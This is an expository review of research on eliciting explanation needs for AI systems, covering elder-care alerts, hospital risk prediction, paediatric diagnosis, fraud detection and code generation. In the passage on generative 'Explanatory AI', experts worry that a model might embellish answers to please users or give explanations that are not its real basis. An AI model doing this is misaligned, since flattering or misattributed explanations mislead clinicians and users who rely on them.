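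Caregivers and developers agreed on a sketch of a robot for carrying dirty laundry but understood it differently. The laundry container in the sketch was too small to be useful. The caregivers presumably took it as a symbol and didn't comment on its size, while the developers assumed the real one had to be bigger. The developers built a container with such a high opening that caregivers might have to lift bags of wet laundry, weighing up to 15 kg, to chest height.

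The other robot filled glasses and offered them to residents, who often drink too little. It moved so quietly that some people in the common room didn't notice it coming and were startled when it offered them a drink. The developers fixed this on the spot by having it say "Good morning" as it came in. This problem was almost impossible to find on paper because pictures have no sound.

An explanation in a storyboard has the same weakness, because people read it under different conditions than they would at home. A workshop participant who reads "Unusual inactivity. Contacts notified." is awake, wearing her glasses and expecting a researcher's questions. She may find the message clear and still be frightened by it at home at three in the morning.

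Compagna and Kohlbacher also found limits to what people could contribute. When the researchers asked caregivers how to improve the recording of residents' drinks, the caregivers could hardly think beyond the documentation software they already used. The residents gave few responses despite repeated interviews. Many were near the end of their lives, and about half of those who had taken part in developing the scenarios died before the first pilot. (The authors warn against applying this to older people in general, since residents of a nursing home are an unusual group.)

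They recommend more detailed drawings and earlier pilot runs, which follows directly from what went wrong. They also suggest that designers can sometimes ignore users' feedback when the new design is "obviously" better than the current one. This advice is riskier, because a bigger laundry container must have seemed obviously better to the developers.

A different remedy is to let older people help write the scenarios, as Tunc, Nijboer and colleagues propose in *Scenario-based Co-design with Older Adults* (2023), a project on technology against loneliness. They start from the premise that people often abandon technology that doesn't fit their needs. To get deeper and more relatable stories, they involve several groups of stakeholders and add dilemma-driven design, which looks for situations where a person has conflicting wishes. Ruth's dilemma would be that she wants someone to find her if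 she falls but doesn't want anyone to know how she spends her nights, and a designer in a hurry could easily leave out the second wish.

Tunc and colleagues weren't looking for explanation needs, so their work doesn't show that co-written stories reveal more of those needs. Older co-writers who have never lived with sensors would also be guessing about parts of the story. But they would be guessing about their own lives, which should prevent the cruder mistakes, such as including a tablet that nobody would read in the dark.

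### What older people and care workers want to know

Researchers have since asked real people about explanations at home, which allows a rough check on needs like Ruth's. Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, showed storyboards to 23 older adults. Their method, Speed Dating, presents people with a series of brief design ideas so that they can compare them and discover their own limits. The storyboards showed a fictional robot in two kinds of situation, routine reminders and emergency alerts, with several possible explanations of what it did.

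The robot's explanations drew on different sources of information in the home, such as an earlier conversation with the user or current readings from an activity sensor or a wearable device. The researchers took these types of source from earlier fieldwork with older adults, which partly answers the objection that designers only write down their own assumptions. They kept the storyboards rough because a polished prototype can lead older participants to comment on the unfamiliar interface instead of the situation.

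When the system reminds a user to take a pill, she may ask, "Why are you reminding me now?" She may ask because she remembers things differently from the system, or because she doubts that it is reliable at all. Showing her the prescribed time might settle the disagreement, but it wouldn't do much to ease the doubt.

The explanations participants wanted depended heavily on the situation, and they judged an explanation's value by how risky the situation seemed. They responded differently to explanations based on past conversations and those based on live observation. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), a follow-up study that reuses some of these sources, reports that participants treated the apparent source of the robot's knowledge as an explanation in itself. Tone and framing also mattered. Participants often saw an explanation as part of a conversation in which they could ask further questions,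 whereas a scenario writer might have planned a single message.

This supports part of the table above. Mathur and colleagues report that explanations can help people judge how urgent something is and what to do about it, which are roughly Anna's and Marek's problems. The findings on privacy are less straightforward. Some participants who lived with a partner imagined explanations as "windows" into each other's daily routines, and saw this as a benefit. Ruth may not feel the same about a daughter two hours away, and the researchers say they didn't set out to analyse caregiving relationships.

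A news item from the lead author's university, Georgia Tech's *New Study Shows Explainability is a Must for Older Adults*, draws the stronger conclusion that older adults aren't likely to trust conversational AI unless it clearly explains its suggestions. The study can't establish that, because its 23 participants discussed drawings of a robot that doesn't exist. It didn't compare living with a robot that explains itself to living with one that doesn't.

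In the Netherlands, van Leersum and Peine (2025), in *Only practical knowledge or knowing the algorithm?*, held 21 scenario-based interviews about explainable AI with professionals in long-term care. Some worked for companies, some managed care and some provided it. In this kind of study, the scenario gives interviewees something specific to respond to, and the researcher identifies needs from their answers rather than from the scenario itself.

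Researchers can also vary the scenarios to learn what the need for explanation depends on. In *Situativity, functionality and trust*, an interview study on AI in medicine, healthcare stakeholders discussed two scenarios, one about diagnosis and one about documentation, that differed in how much the AI influenced decisions.

The Dutch professionals disagreed about what explainable AI is. Some took it to mean knowing the algorithm, and others a practical understanding of the system. The level of explanation they needed also differed between the three contexts. A related conference abstract, *Ageing with AI: Imaginaries of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes explanations with a practical layer, one about the data and possibly one about the algorithm, so that people can go as deep as their skills and knowledge allow. Marek might start with the practical layer and look at the data only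 when an alert puzzles him.

None of the 21 was an older person receiving care, and the researchers recommended including older adults next. For *What should AI explain to you?*, Van Leersum (2026) interviewed 28 people aged 66 to 86, all living in their own homes. Two older adults who checked the interview guide advised her not to begin with AI because the topic could be frightening, so she began with technology in general and worked towards AI.

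She sorts their opinions into five views:

- A small number thought that explanations were unnecessary and that AI works best if people don't interfere with it.
- Some thought that explanations would be pointless for them personally, because they wouldn't understand them.
- Some wanted explanations for themselves, ranging from every detail to a basic idea of how the system reached a decision and what to do with it.
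- Some wanted another person, such as a care professional, to understand the explanation and pass it on.
- Some wanted to question the system and reach a decision together with it.

The fourth view adds a need that Ruth's story missed. The table considers Marek only as someone choosing which flat to visit. If Ruth is one of the people who want help, he'll also have to explain to her the next morning why the system woke everybody up, so he'll need an explanation he can repeat in ordinary words. This changes his requirement, because a comparison with Ruth's usual nights may be good enough for ranking three alerts but awkward to read out to her.

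Two of van Leersum's participants had experienced something similar to the story. One wore a watch that messages the wearer's son after a fall. It once detected a fall that hadn't happened. The wearer noticed in time to correct it, but wasn't sure what would have happened otherwise. The son might have received a worrying message or even sent an ambulance. In the table, Ruth also needs to know who receives an alert and how to stop it.

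The other participant sometimes felt afraid at home and worried that nobody would find her if something went wrong. Her home-care provider suggested motion sensors, and she agreed without knowing how they worked. She disliked the app that came with them, even more so after a talk show warned about AI and privacy. After three days, one of her daughters texted to ask whether everything was all right, because the sensors hadn't detected her in the living room that morning. The participant had left early to meet a friend. She was badly frightened and told the provider to remove everything. She now sends her daughters a message every morning.

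The daughter's problem was almost the same as Anna's. The sensors had correctly detected that nobody had been in the living room, but she couldn't tell whether her mother had gone out early or had an emergency. A more detailed alert might have helped the daughter, for instance by reporting that the front door had opened at eight, if the system had a sensor there. But it might well not have helped her mother, who already disliked the idea of someone else receiving messages about her movements, because it would have revealed more of them.

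Ruth's scenario assumes that she will keep the system, and all three requirements are ways to improve it. The real woman chose a solution that doesn't need explaining. A team that asks only which explanation would help may never learn that a user would prefer such a solution, so at least one of its scenarios should allow the person to get rid of the system.

Van Leersum's interviews also have limits. Her 28 participants were volunteers from three associations for older people. Only three knowingly used AI, and 18 received no care. When people couldn't define explainable AI, she gave them a definition before asking what they thought of it. So for most of them, the five views are opinions about something they had only just heard of. The two stories about false alarms are probably better evidence of need because those people had lived with the device, but two stories can't show how common the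 problem is.

### Different needs at different stages

People also need explanations of an AI system before it reaches a home. Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Who needs to know what, when?*, studied this at a large technology and consulting company they call TechCorp. In August and September 2019 they interviewed 30 employees who had worked on AI projects involving text, such as sorting medical documents or analysing contracts. All of them had explained to someone how such a system worked. The researchers asked who received the explanation, what it contained, how the employee delivered it and what made it difficult. Many employees shared their screens to show the slides, papers or dashboards they had used.

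The employees described explanations they had actually had to give, so the researchers didn't have to imagine the situation, as they would when writing a scenario.

The researchers arrange their findings by stage of the "AI lifecycle", from model development to validation in a proof of concept (a trial meant to show a client that the idea works) and then deployment. The audience and its needs changed between stages. Sometimes people had to understand a model's inner workings or the data behind it, and sometimes a high-level account of its design was enough. Others wanted to know which ethical considerations had gone into the model, why its results didn't match their expectations, or what a business should do with those results.

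Ruth's alert system illustrates how such needs might arise at different stages. During development, an engineer needs to know whether the training data include people who spend the night in an armchair, because the model may otherwise mistake this for an emergency. During the proof of concept, the manager of the home-care service wants to know why the system flagged six clients whom her nurses considered well. Ruth, Anna and Marek become involved only at deployment, after the engineer and the manager have made choices that limit what anyone can tell them. For example, if nobody recorded the false alerts during the trial, Marek's screen can't show on the first night how often they occurred.

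Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that a model's position within a larger product also shapes which explanations people need and who needs them. In one TechCorp project, a service for pharmaceutical companies identified influential people in medicine. Its central task was entity resolution, or working out whether different records refer to the same person, so the model for this task was close to what the customer used. In another project, a model classified text for a platform that helped people find obligations in legal contracts, and it was further from the final service. A scenario that features only the finished product would leave out the colleagues who have to build on a model's output and who also need explanations.

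Employees also found it hard to match explanations to what clients knew about AI, and to choose between a simple account and a complete one. Knowledge varied within their own teams, and some employees worried about revealing too much.

Only two of the 30 participants were user experience designers, and none was a client or an end user. TechCorp's projects were proprietary, so the researchers had difficulty reaching people outside the company. The employees' accounts of users' needs are therefore second-hand, although the explanations they described were real.

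## Predicting complications in hospital: starting from the questions clinicians ask

A story such as Ruth's night can show that a nurse needs to know why one alert ranks above another, but it doesn't give a data scientist anything to program. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) addressed this gap by writing explanation needs as questions a user might ask. They reasoned that because an explanation answers a question, the type of question should narrow down the type of explanation. A doctor who asks "Why is this patient high-risk?" may be satisfied with a list of the factors that raised the score. If she asks "What can I do about it?", the same list may be useless, because she can't change factors such as the patient's age.

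### A bank of questions

The three researchers worked at IBM and called their collection the XAI Question Bank. They started by sorting existing XAI methods by the form of explanation a user would see, such as ranked inputs, rules or similar cases, and worked out which questions each form could answer. Several question types, including "why", "why not" and "what if", came from earlier work by Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who had collected people's questions about software that reacts to its surroundings. Liao's team added questions about how to get a different prediction or keep the current one, because XAI techniques could answer those. They also added questions about a system's data, output and performance, because they took a broad view of what counts as an explanation.

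The table illustrates the resulting nine categories with made-up questions about a system that predicts a patient's risk of an unplanned hospital stay. The last column follows a guide from *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), which builds a design process around the question bank.

| Category | Example question | What could answer it |
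| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Whose records did the system learn from? | A description of the training data, including its gaps |
| Output | What should I do with this score? | A statement of what the score covers and how to use it |
| Performance | For which patients is it often wrong? | Error rates, known limits, or the uncertainty of each prediction |
| How | What does the system generally look at? | The most important inputs overall, or a simplified set of rules |
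| Why | Why is this patient high-risk? | Feature attribution, or similar patients with the same prediction |
| Why not | Why isn't she low-risk? | The features that stand in the way, or typical low-risk patients |
| What if | What would the score be if she stopped smoking? | A display that recalculates the prediction |
| How to be that | What would have to change for her to be low-risk? | A counterfactual explanation |
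| How to still be this | How far could her blood pressure rise without changing the prediction? | The range within which the prediction stays the same |

Liao's team then interviewed 20 designers and other user experience practitioners at IBM, who worked on 16 AI products. Most participants picked a product and listed the questions its users asked before going through the bank on a set of cards. This order let the researchers see what the bank lacked. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and 124 fitted one of the nine categories. The researchers set aside another 22 that made sense only for a particular product, such as a request to summarize an article. The remaining 24 led to five new kinds of question, including questions about how the system will change over time, what a technical term means, and what results other people have had. Counting variations, the bank now holds about 50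 questions.

"Why" questions came up for every product and often ranked at the top, usually because the system had done something unexpected. One participant, who worked on a supply-chain tool, said that knowing why a delivery will be late helps users decide what to do. They can't do anything about the weather, but a quick phone call may fix a small problem.

Questions about performance repeatedly ranked at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Many participants hesitated to show users an accuracy figure. They doubted that laypeople could interpret one, and some thought that small differences in accuracy wouldn't change what anyone did. They thought users needed to know whether the system was good enough for a particular task.

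The practitioners wanted help with specifying needs, including general principles about what a product should explain and a way to find out what their own users needed. They also wanted help with creating solutions, including sample interface elements to show developers. Liao and colleagues match these requests to the "what to explain" and "how to explain" stages of Eiband's process. The question bank mainly helps teams decide what to explain. They can check their product against each category or have users sort the questions as cards.

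All of this comes from what designers know about users' questions, and the designers all worked for one company. The interviews with TechCorp employees had the same weakness. For the next project, the researchers went to the clinicians themselves.

### One clinician's question

The 2021 process has four steps:

1. Designers ask users what they would want to know about the system, why they would ask it, and what a good answer would look like.
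2. Designers group similar questions and choose the groups to concentrate on. They summarise users' reasons separately, as requirements for the design.
3. Designers and AI engineers choose techniques that can answer the priority questions.
4. They build a design, check it against the requirements, and revise both the design and the techniques.

Liao and colleagues developed these steps in workshops with 11 volunteers and then collected feedback from 10 more people, all at the same large technology company. They tried the process on two projects. The crime analytics project had completed only the first half of the process when they published. The other project was a system for a large hospital. It predicts adverse events, such as an unplanned admission with an urgent condition, so that doctors and nurses can find high-risk patients and plan their care.

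The hospital project used a neural network trained mainly on claims to Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme that mostly covers older people. Nine doctors and research nurses took part in the user research, five from the hospital and four through the company. The project team consisted of designers, user researchers, data scientists, software engineers, XAI researchers and a project manager.

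Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewers spent the first half on how participants currently judge and prevent risks, and then asked them to imagine how an AI system could help. They waited until these discussions had produced a definite task for the system before asking what participants would want to understand about it.

One clinician, P1, came up with 12 questions, more than anyone else. Among other things, she wanted to know whether there was "some kind of adjustment or accommodation" she could make in a patient's care, and what had worked for patients with the same risk profile. She explained that guidelines are for a broad population, and she would rather know what works for patients like hers.

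The nine interviews produced 54 questions and 37 passages about the reasons for asking them. The researchers classed P1's question about adjusting care as "how to be that", because she was asking how a high-risk patient could become a lower-risk one. Six of the nine participants asked this type of question. All nine asked "why" questions, five asked about the training data and four asked about performance. These four categories became the priorities, and the team ranked them by the number of questions in each.

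P1's reason for asking fits one of the team's five requirements, which was to help users find the most actionable next steps for a patient. The separate list of requirements is useful because people can ask the same question for different reasons. Users sometimes asked "why" to learn something new about the patient, and sometimes to judge whether the prediction was reliable.

Designers and engineers then met several times to match the four categories to techniques. For "how to be that", they chose the Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM), which searches for the features that would alter the prediction most if they changed. CEM also calculates how much each change would affect the prediction, so a doctor could see when an intervention was hardly worth the effort.

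The initial design showed CEM's output almost unchanged, as a list of risk factors to eliminate. When the team checked this list against the requirement, it failed badly. It included a past visit to the emergency department, which no doctor can undo, and it didn't explain how to eliminate any of the factors. The designers remembered that another participant, P4, had wanted suggestions with reasonable actions and costs, and had joked about having to call everyone born in July.

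The engineers stopped the algorithm from suggesting features that nobody can change. With advice from medical experts, the team then linked the remaining features to practical help where possible. If a patient was at risk of pneumonia, the screen showed information about the vaccine and a link to order it. For smokers, it linked to programmes that help people stop.

To answer "why" questions, the same prototype showed a bar chart of the factors that raised or lowered a patient's risk. For questions about data, it had a pop-up panel with the source and size of the training data, the patients' demographics, and the common kinds of missing data. It also showed a confidence level with each prediction.

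### From the question to the technique

Neither the Freeletics process nor Wolf's scenarios would have been enough for the hospital team. Freeletics users chose facts that employees already knew, and the company wrote short texts about them. At the hospital, nobody knew which changes would lower a particular patient's score until an algorithm calculated them. The type of question gave engineers a short list of algorithms to consider, which designers could discuss without following the mathematics.

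This link also protects a team from its own habits. One data scientist remarked that in XAI everyone talks about LIME and SHAP, two popular methods of feature attribution. (Habit still had some influence on the hospital project. For the "why" questions, the team passed over both methods for one whose code it could reuse from an earlier project.)

Users' questions can affect the choice of model if a team starts early enough. The team might accept a less accurate model because people can see directly how it works. The hospital team no longer had this option because it had already chosen the neural network for its performance.

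However, categorizing P1's question lost part of it. She wanted to know what had worked for similar patients. CEM identifies the factors that matter for one patient's score, but the advice attached to those factors came from general guidelines and resources, the kind of information she had said was not personal enough. A technique that finds comparable patients and shows what happened to them would have been closer to her request, if the hospital had the records for it.

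Another problem is that a change that lowers the risk score may not help the patient. CEM calculates what would change the model's prediction. Suppose patients who take a certain drug are usually sicker, so the model associates the drug with higher risk. Stopping the drug would lower the score but might seriously harm the patient. The medical experts who advised the team would probably catch such a suggestion, but a less careful team could pass it on to doctors. Liao and colleagues warn that their guide leaves out technical nuances, including concerns about the reliability and safety of some of its techniques.

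The engineers also gave a substitute answer to the performance questions. Participants had asked which patients the system might work worse for. The engineers doubted that general descriptions of such limits would hold widely or be of much use, so they displayed the model's confidence in each prediction instead. This helps with individual cases, but a model can be confident and wrong about a kind of patient it has rarely seen, and the clinicians were worried about those patients.

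Designers took the prototype back to the same participants and used their feedback to improve it. The paper omits the results of that round and the final system for proprietary reasons. It shows how clinicians' questions can shape what appears on the screen, but it contains no evidence that clinicians understood the predictions better or that fewer patients had complications.

### Questions nobody asks

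This process, like later workshops on AI tools that write code, starts from users' questions, so it depends on people asking about the right things. The hospital's model had learned mainly from insurance claims, which record what doctors billed for and may contain little about someone who rarely sees a doctor. A nurse who assumes that the system uses her ward notes has no reason to ask what data it was trained on. Four of the nine participants didn't ask about the training data. They still got the pop-up panel because the other five had asked, but if nobody had, the interviews would have given the team no reason to build it.

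P1, who asked the most questions, had worked a great deal with AI systems. Liao and colleagues noticed that participants' experience with AI affected both the number and the range of their questions. This is a problem because the people with the least experience are probably the most likely to misunderstand the system. Ranking categories by the number of questions makes the problem worse, since P1 alone asked 12 of the 54.

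The authors' main remedy is to use the bank as a checklist. Users mark the questions that apply to them, which lets a team cover more questions with few participants. The authors say a team can even do this without users, though the needs are then the team's guesses again. For a very unfamiliar system, they suggest using scenarios or rough prototypes to help people think of questions. They also expect new questions to come up while people try out a design.

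The earlier interviews show how much a prompt can matter. Designers could recall only three user questions about counterfactuals, but when they saw the idea on a card, they thought of several uses for it, such as letting supply-chain managers test different plans. Liao and colleagues comment that knowing about a new type of explanation could change what users ask for.

A checklist doesn't help when users are sure of something false. Someone who wrongly believes that the system reads ward notes will skip the question about data sources because she thinks she knows the answer. Eiband's comparison of users' and experts' mental models could reveal that mistake, so a team has good reason to combine the two methods.

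The bank also has gaps, partly because it began with what algorithms could answer. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tested it with 12 art historians. Each spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud while searching museum collections with an AI image search tool. The researchers didn't encourage them to talk about explanations. They then compared the transcripts with the bank and wrote 11 new questions for needs it didn't cover. The art historians often asked who had made the tool. They also wanted to know what a button did, how many pictures from a particular museum the tool could recommend, and whether it learned from their own searches.

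Liao's team left usability out of the question bank because existing usability guidelines didn't explain how to act on them. Sipos and colleagues object that a user need should count even if a team can't meet it, which seems right. They also had trouble telling some of the bank's questions apart, such as "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" Three researchers needed long discussions to separate these, so a busy nurse with a checklist is unlikely to manage it.

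Some researchers ask people what they would do with a system instead of what they would ask it. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), doctors worked with a mock health record, and teachers imagined using an AI system to help place students in computer science courses. The researchers catalogued the actions people described and the information they needed to take them. *It's still 100% on me* (2026) used a similar exercise with American physicians deciding on a drug dosage. A physician doesn't need to know the word "variable" to say that she wants to find out whether the tool considered a patient's background. This makes it easier for people without technical knowledge to contribute, but the physician still has to suspect that the tool may have ignored it.

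### Six paediatricians who wanted almost everything

In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) studied a system that suggests diagnoses in child health. They gave doctors a full list of possible explanations to rate, so the doctors did not have to come up with their own. They wanted to produce design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems. Each pattern describes what the user needs to know, shows a sample interface element that meets the need and, unless the design is obvious, explains why it is a good solution. Unlike Liao's guide, which helps designers get from a question to an algorithm, the patterns help them turn a need into an interface.

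Their method, DoReMi, is named after its three parts: domain analysis, requirements elicitation and assessment, and multi-modal interaction design and evaluation. For the domain analysis, they read the literature on medical decisions and extracted 20 pieces of information that an explanation of a diagnosis might contain, such as the evidence against the diagnosis, similar cases, and how certain the diagnosis is.

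To find out which of these a doctor needs, the researchers recruited six Dutch paediatricians with an average of almost 19 years' experience. The doctors read a fictitious file on Miriam, a seven-year-old with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and all six thought ADHD was the likely diagnosis. They then rated how important each piece of information would be in explaining the diagnosis to a colleague or to Miriam's mother. Finally, they imagined a computer system that either agreed with them or found nothing abnormal, and rated what they would want to learn from it.

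They wanted nearly everything. Each of the 20 items got the highest rating from at least one doctor. Seven items were important or very important to all six, whether or not the system agreed with them:

- the information behind the diagnosis
- the evidence for it
- the evidence against it
- other possible diagnoses
- the system's certainty
- the information that would make it more certain
- its performance on similar cases

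The doctors cared more about contrary evidence when a machine was explaining a diagnosis than when they were explaining one themselves. They said the system would be valuable mainly because it would let them be more critical. All six expected to want less explanation as they got used to the system, but thought they would still want to know the evidence for and against a diagnosis and how certain the system was.

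Since the ratings ruled out so little, the researchers designed patterns for all 20 items and combined them into 12. The study therefore confirmed the list without narrowing it. Doctors could rate every item as important because they didn't have to choose between them. If the researchers had allowed each doctor only five items, as a card-sorting exercise might, they would have learned more about priorities. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues themselves advise against showing everything at once, because too much detail may lead clinicians to accept the system's advice without thinking it through.

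The patterns contain useful details that a list of needs would miss. The designers had planned to express certainty as the probability that a diagnosis was correct, but found that this could confuse people, who might take 50% for a random guess or assume that anything lower meant another diagnosis was more likely. A diagnosis at 40% can still be the most likely of several. The designers switched to five levels described in words, much as a colleague might say that ADHD is her best guess but she isn't quite sure.

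The same six doctors later rated all 12 designs in a printed booklet. They generally rated the designs as important and easy to understand, but one doctor didn't understand the design for trying out different patient data. Another didn't understand the one showing the system's past performance, even though all six had rated it as important or very important.

These results are the opinions of people who were judging drawings and had already helped set the requirements. The researchers acknowledge that such ratings give only an estimate of how explanations affect understanding and trust. They say the next step is to build a prototype and measure what people do with it.

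The paediatricians knew little about AI but ranked performance near the top, whereas designers at IBM had ranked it near the bottom, especially for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions. The results don't quite contradict each other, because a diagnosis is a critical decision, but a medical team that relied on the designers' ranking might have left out performance information, which every doctor in this study wanted.

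Users' interest in counterfactuals depends on the task. Six of the nine participants in the adverse-events project asked how they could change a patient's risk. The paediatricians were less interested in how the diagnosis would have changed if Miriam had answered a question differently. A doctor may be able to reduce a patient's risk of a complication, but Miriam's symptoms are facts the diagnosis has to account for.

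### Reasons that fit the work

The question bank and the design patterns both rely heavily on techniques that describe how a system reached its output. But Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* that practitioners mostly want to know why a recommendation makes sense in their own work. They call systems that would explain this "Explanatory AI". If a system recommends a different dose of a drug, feature attribution might show that kidney function contributed +0.15 to the result. An explanatory system would describe in ordinary language how the patient's kidneys affect the safe dose and answer follow-up questions. Generative models could write these explanations and adapt them for a trainee or someone still learning German.

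To find out what practitioners need, the researchers interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and observed them during regular shifts. They also interviewed six AI experts from their own professional network. They derived five requirements and ten design principles from this material and from research on how people explain things to each other. They then drew five mock-ups. In one, a nurse treating a wound can choose between "Help me now" and "Teach me why".

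The care workers' remarks support part of the argument. They wanted explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague and related to the patient in their care. One described going on autopilot after ten shifts in a row. The researchers noted that people often read only the first sentence of a long text, and that some staff avoided writing documentation for fear of making mistakes in German. A chart of feature weights would probably not help in these situations.

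The evidence for the main claim is weaker. Meske and colleagues report that the care workers never said they wanted to understand how an algorithm works. But most of the needs quoted in the paper are about documenting care, learning practical tasks such as putting on a bandage, or coping with language barriers and poor digital training. Hardly any are about a recommendation from an AI system, so the workers had few chances to ask how one was produced. In the project on adverse events, the clinician P1 asked which algorithm produced the predictions and why the developers had chosen it. She wanted to know when to rely on her own experience instead.

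The AI experts liked the flexibility of generated explanations, and one complained of having 30 plots "slapped down" in front of them by XAI tools. But they also worried that a generative model might read too much into the data, embellish an answer to please the user, or give a false explanation, which in medicine could be fatal. One expert warned that the further an explanation moves from the model's numbers, the harder it is to trace where the information came from. Meske and colleagues accept explanations that describe the model somewhat less accurately if people can follow them, and they recommend stricter checks where mistakes would be more serious.

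Suppose the hospital's risk model flags a patient because her claims contain many emergency visits, and a language model then explains the score by citing her weak heart. That explanation may be medically sound and may well convince her doctor, but it isn't why the model flagged her. If the emergency visits were a billing error, feature attribution could help the doctor notice it, but the explanation about her heart would make the mistaken score look reasonable.

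Meske and colleagues haven't built a system that follows their principles, so nobody knows whether one would help care workers understand recommendations or make better decisions. They call for studies that compare such systems with conventional XAI. Those studies would need to include wrong recommendations, because an explanation that makes every recommendation sound sensible would seem helpful if all the recommendations were right.

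## Fraud analysts and programmers: scenarios tried on the people who do the work

A fraud analyst at a bank has a routine for judging suspicious payments. When software flags a payment, an explanation is useful to her if it helps with a step in that routine. Cirqueira, Nedbal and colleagues (2020), in *Scenario-based requirements elicitation for user-centric explainable AI*, used scenarios to identify those steps. They developed the scenarios with banking fraud experts who were about to start working with AI models, whereas Wolf's method lets designers imagine the user.

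The researchers interviewed the experts about their problems and practices, then reviewed research on XAI and on visual tools for fraud detection to check whether the scenarios would apply elsewhere. From this they identified 13 tasks that analysts perform when reviewing a case. The partner was Raiffeisenlandesbank Oberösterreich, a regional bank in Austria, according to the project page of the Innovation Value Institute, an Irish research centre. The literature review was a sensible check, but a weaker one than interviews at a second bank, because it could only confirm what other researchers had already noticed.

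### From an analyst's task to a requirement

Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica's 2021 follow-up, *Towards Design Principles for User-Centric Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, grouped the 13 tasks into seven requirements and matched them to types of explanation.

| Requirement | What the analyst should get | What could provide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System confidence and limitations | How likely each case is to be fraud, and how well the model performs | Probabilities, and cases that fool the model |
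| Similarity and previous pattern matching | Similar and dissimilar cases to compare | Typical cases and exceptions |
| Interactivity | A way to explore details while comparing cases | Counterfactual explanations, example cases |
| Relationships | How attributes relate within and across cases | Feature attribution for particular cases |
| Importance of attributes | Which attributes the model relies on overall | A ranking of attributes |
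| Inference path | The model's reasoning in language an analyst can read | Rules, decision trees |
| Impact on specific decisions | How attributes affected this classification | Feature attribution, counterfactual explanations |

A made-up scenario shows how a story can lead to the second requirement:

> Lena reviews alerts at a bank. The system flags a transfer of €1,900 from a retired teacher to someone he has never paid before, made on a phone he has never used. She has five minutes. She searches last month's confirmed frauds for anything similar, then looks for honest customers who had just bought a new phone and paid a new builder.

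Lena is comparing and contrasting cases. Cirqueira's team grouped these tasks with clustering cases under "similarity and previous pattern matching". The system therefore has to show her similar and dissimilar cases, and a bar chart of the attributes behind the alert wouldn't be enough. To meet this requirement, the researchers chose to show "prototypes", which are typical cases, and "criticisms", which are cases that don't fit the pattern.

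The software captures only part of Lena's task. The researchers' mock-up found similar transactions by comparing their feature attribution scores, so two payments counted as similar if the same attributes had influenced the model in the same way. Lena might instead group payments by the trick the fraudster used, which isn't among the model's six attributes (such as the amount, the device and the receiver's location). At least 93% of the transactions it retrieved had the same classification as the case under review, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether an analyst would have found them worth comparing.

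Cirqueira and colleagues also tried to estimate users' confidence in the explanations without involving any users. They changed the attributes that an explanation named as important and counted how many changes it took to flip the model's prediction. They judged the explanation good if this took fewer changes than with randomly chosen attributes. The two main attribution methods passed in six of eight customer cases. The test measures whether an explanation is faithful to the model, which matters, but an analyst's confidence in an explanation can be higher or lower than its faithfulness warrants.

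The researchers showed the requirements, and the design principles derived from them, to fraud experts at the bank. The experts found the wording of the first version ambiguous, so the team rewrote it and held hour-long interviews with three of them, all with at least three years' experience. The three agreed the new version matched their work, but they wanted examples of cases and of fraudulent "customer journeys". The researchers suggested adding scenarios like those from 2020, and the experts agreed these would help.

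The researchers had turned stories into an abstract list of requirements, but the specialists still wanted the stories. A requirement such as "relationships" is hard to interpret without a specific payment as an example.

The list also rules out very little. Almost every common type of explanation would meet at least one of its seven requirements, much as the paediatricians in the previous section rated almost every item as important. Some of the wording may have contributed to this breadth, because "importance of attributes used by the AI model" already sounds like a technique, while "similarity" describes something an analyst does. One expert was more selective and would use feature attribution to filter out the simpler cases, keeping the other methods for the critical ones. However, the three experts were judging descriptions, and they said they would have liked an interactive prototype.

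### Alex and the Roman numerals

Programmers presented a different difficulty, because most software engineers had never used an AI system that writes code when Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) did the research for *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*. The researchers couldn't ask about an existing routine, so they had to give people enough experience of such a system to react to.

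The team held nine online workshops with 43 employees of a large technology company. The paper calls them all software engineers, although only 17 had that job title. The others included data scientists, researchers and software architects. Forty had worked with AI before, partly because the team gave priority to people who had, so the group probably knew more about AI than most programmers.

Each workshop had three to six participants and lasted a little over an hour. There were three on each of these uses:

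- translating code from one programming language to another
- completing code that a programmer has started
- turning an instruction in English into code

The facilitator introduced Alex, an invented software engineer whose team is getting an AI system. Participants saw one of Alex's tasks and the code a real AI system had produced for it. For translation, the researchers used TransCoder, a research model, on a short program that converts whole numbers to Roman numerals. They chose this example partly because the translation contained a subtle bug, which the facilitator pointed out. For the other two uses, GitHub Copilot wrote code to count prime numbers.

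The facilitator asked participants to imagine they were Alex and write down what he would want to know. They worked alone for seven minutes, writing questions on virtual sticky notes, then grouped similar notes while explaining their reasoning aloud. Each person then cast up to three votes for the most important questions and explained the choice. The individual writing produced a lot of questions, and the discussion let people build on each other's ideas and say why they were asking.

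Sun's team sorted the questions into 11 categories, which the table lists from most to least frequent. The example questions are paraphrases.

| Category | Example question |
| --- | --- |
| Input | How specific do my instructions need to be? |
| Output | Will the translated code keep my variable names? |
| How | How does the system generate code? |
| Performance | How correct is the translation? |
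| How to | How can I get more efficient code? |
| Control | Can I choose which packages it uses? |
| Why and why not | Why didn't my input work? |
| Data | Where did the training code come from? |
| System requirements and impact | Can I use it in a closed-source project? |
| Limitations | What situations doesn't it cover? |
| What if | What happens if the input is invalid? |

Most of these categories also appear in the question bank that the hospital team used, but input, control, system requirements and limitations had not been prominent there. Input was the largest category, with about 16% of all questions. Here "input" means what the user gives the system, whereas in the question bank it meant training data. A hospital's risk model takes its input from existing records, so a doctor has little reason to wonder how to phrase it, but a code generator's output depends heavily on what the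 programmer types. Participants wanted to know, for example, whether they could describe a whole problem in one sentence or had to break it into pieces.

Some questions were based on mistaken ideas about how the systems worked. Less experienced participants generally asked fewer questions. One participant wondered whether learning to word instructions for the AI was any different from learning a programming language.

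### Showing mistakes, and leaving gaps

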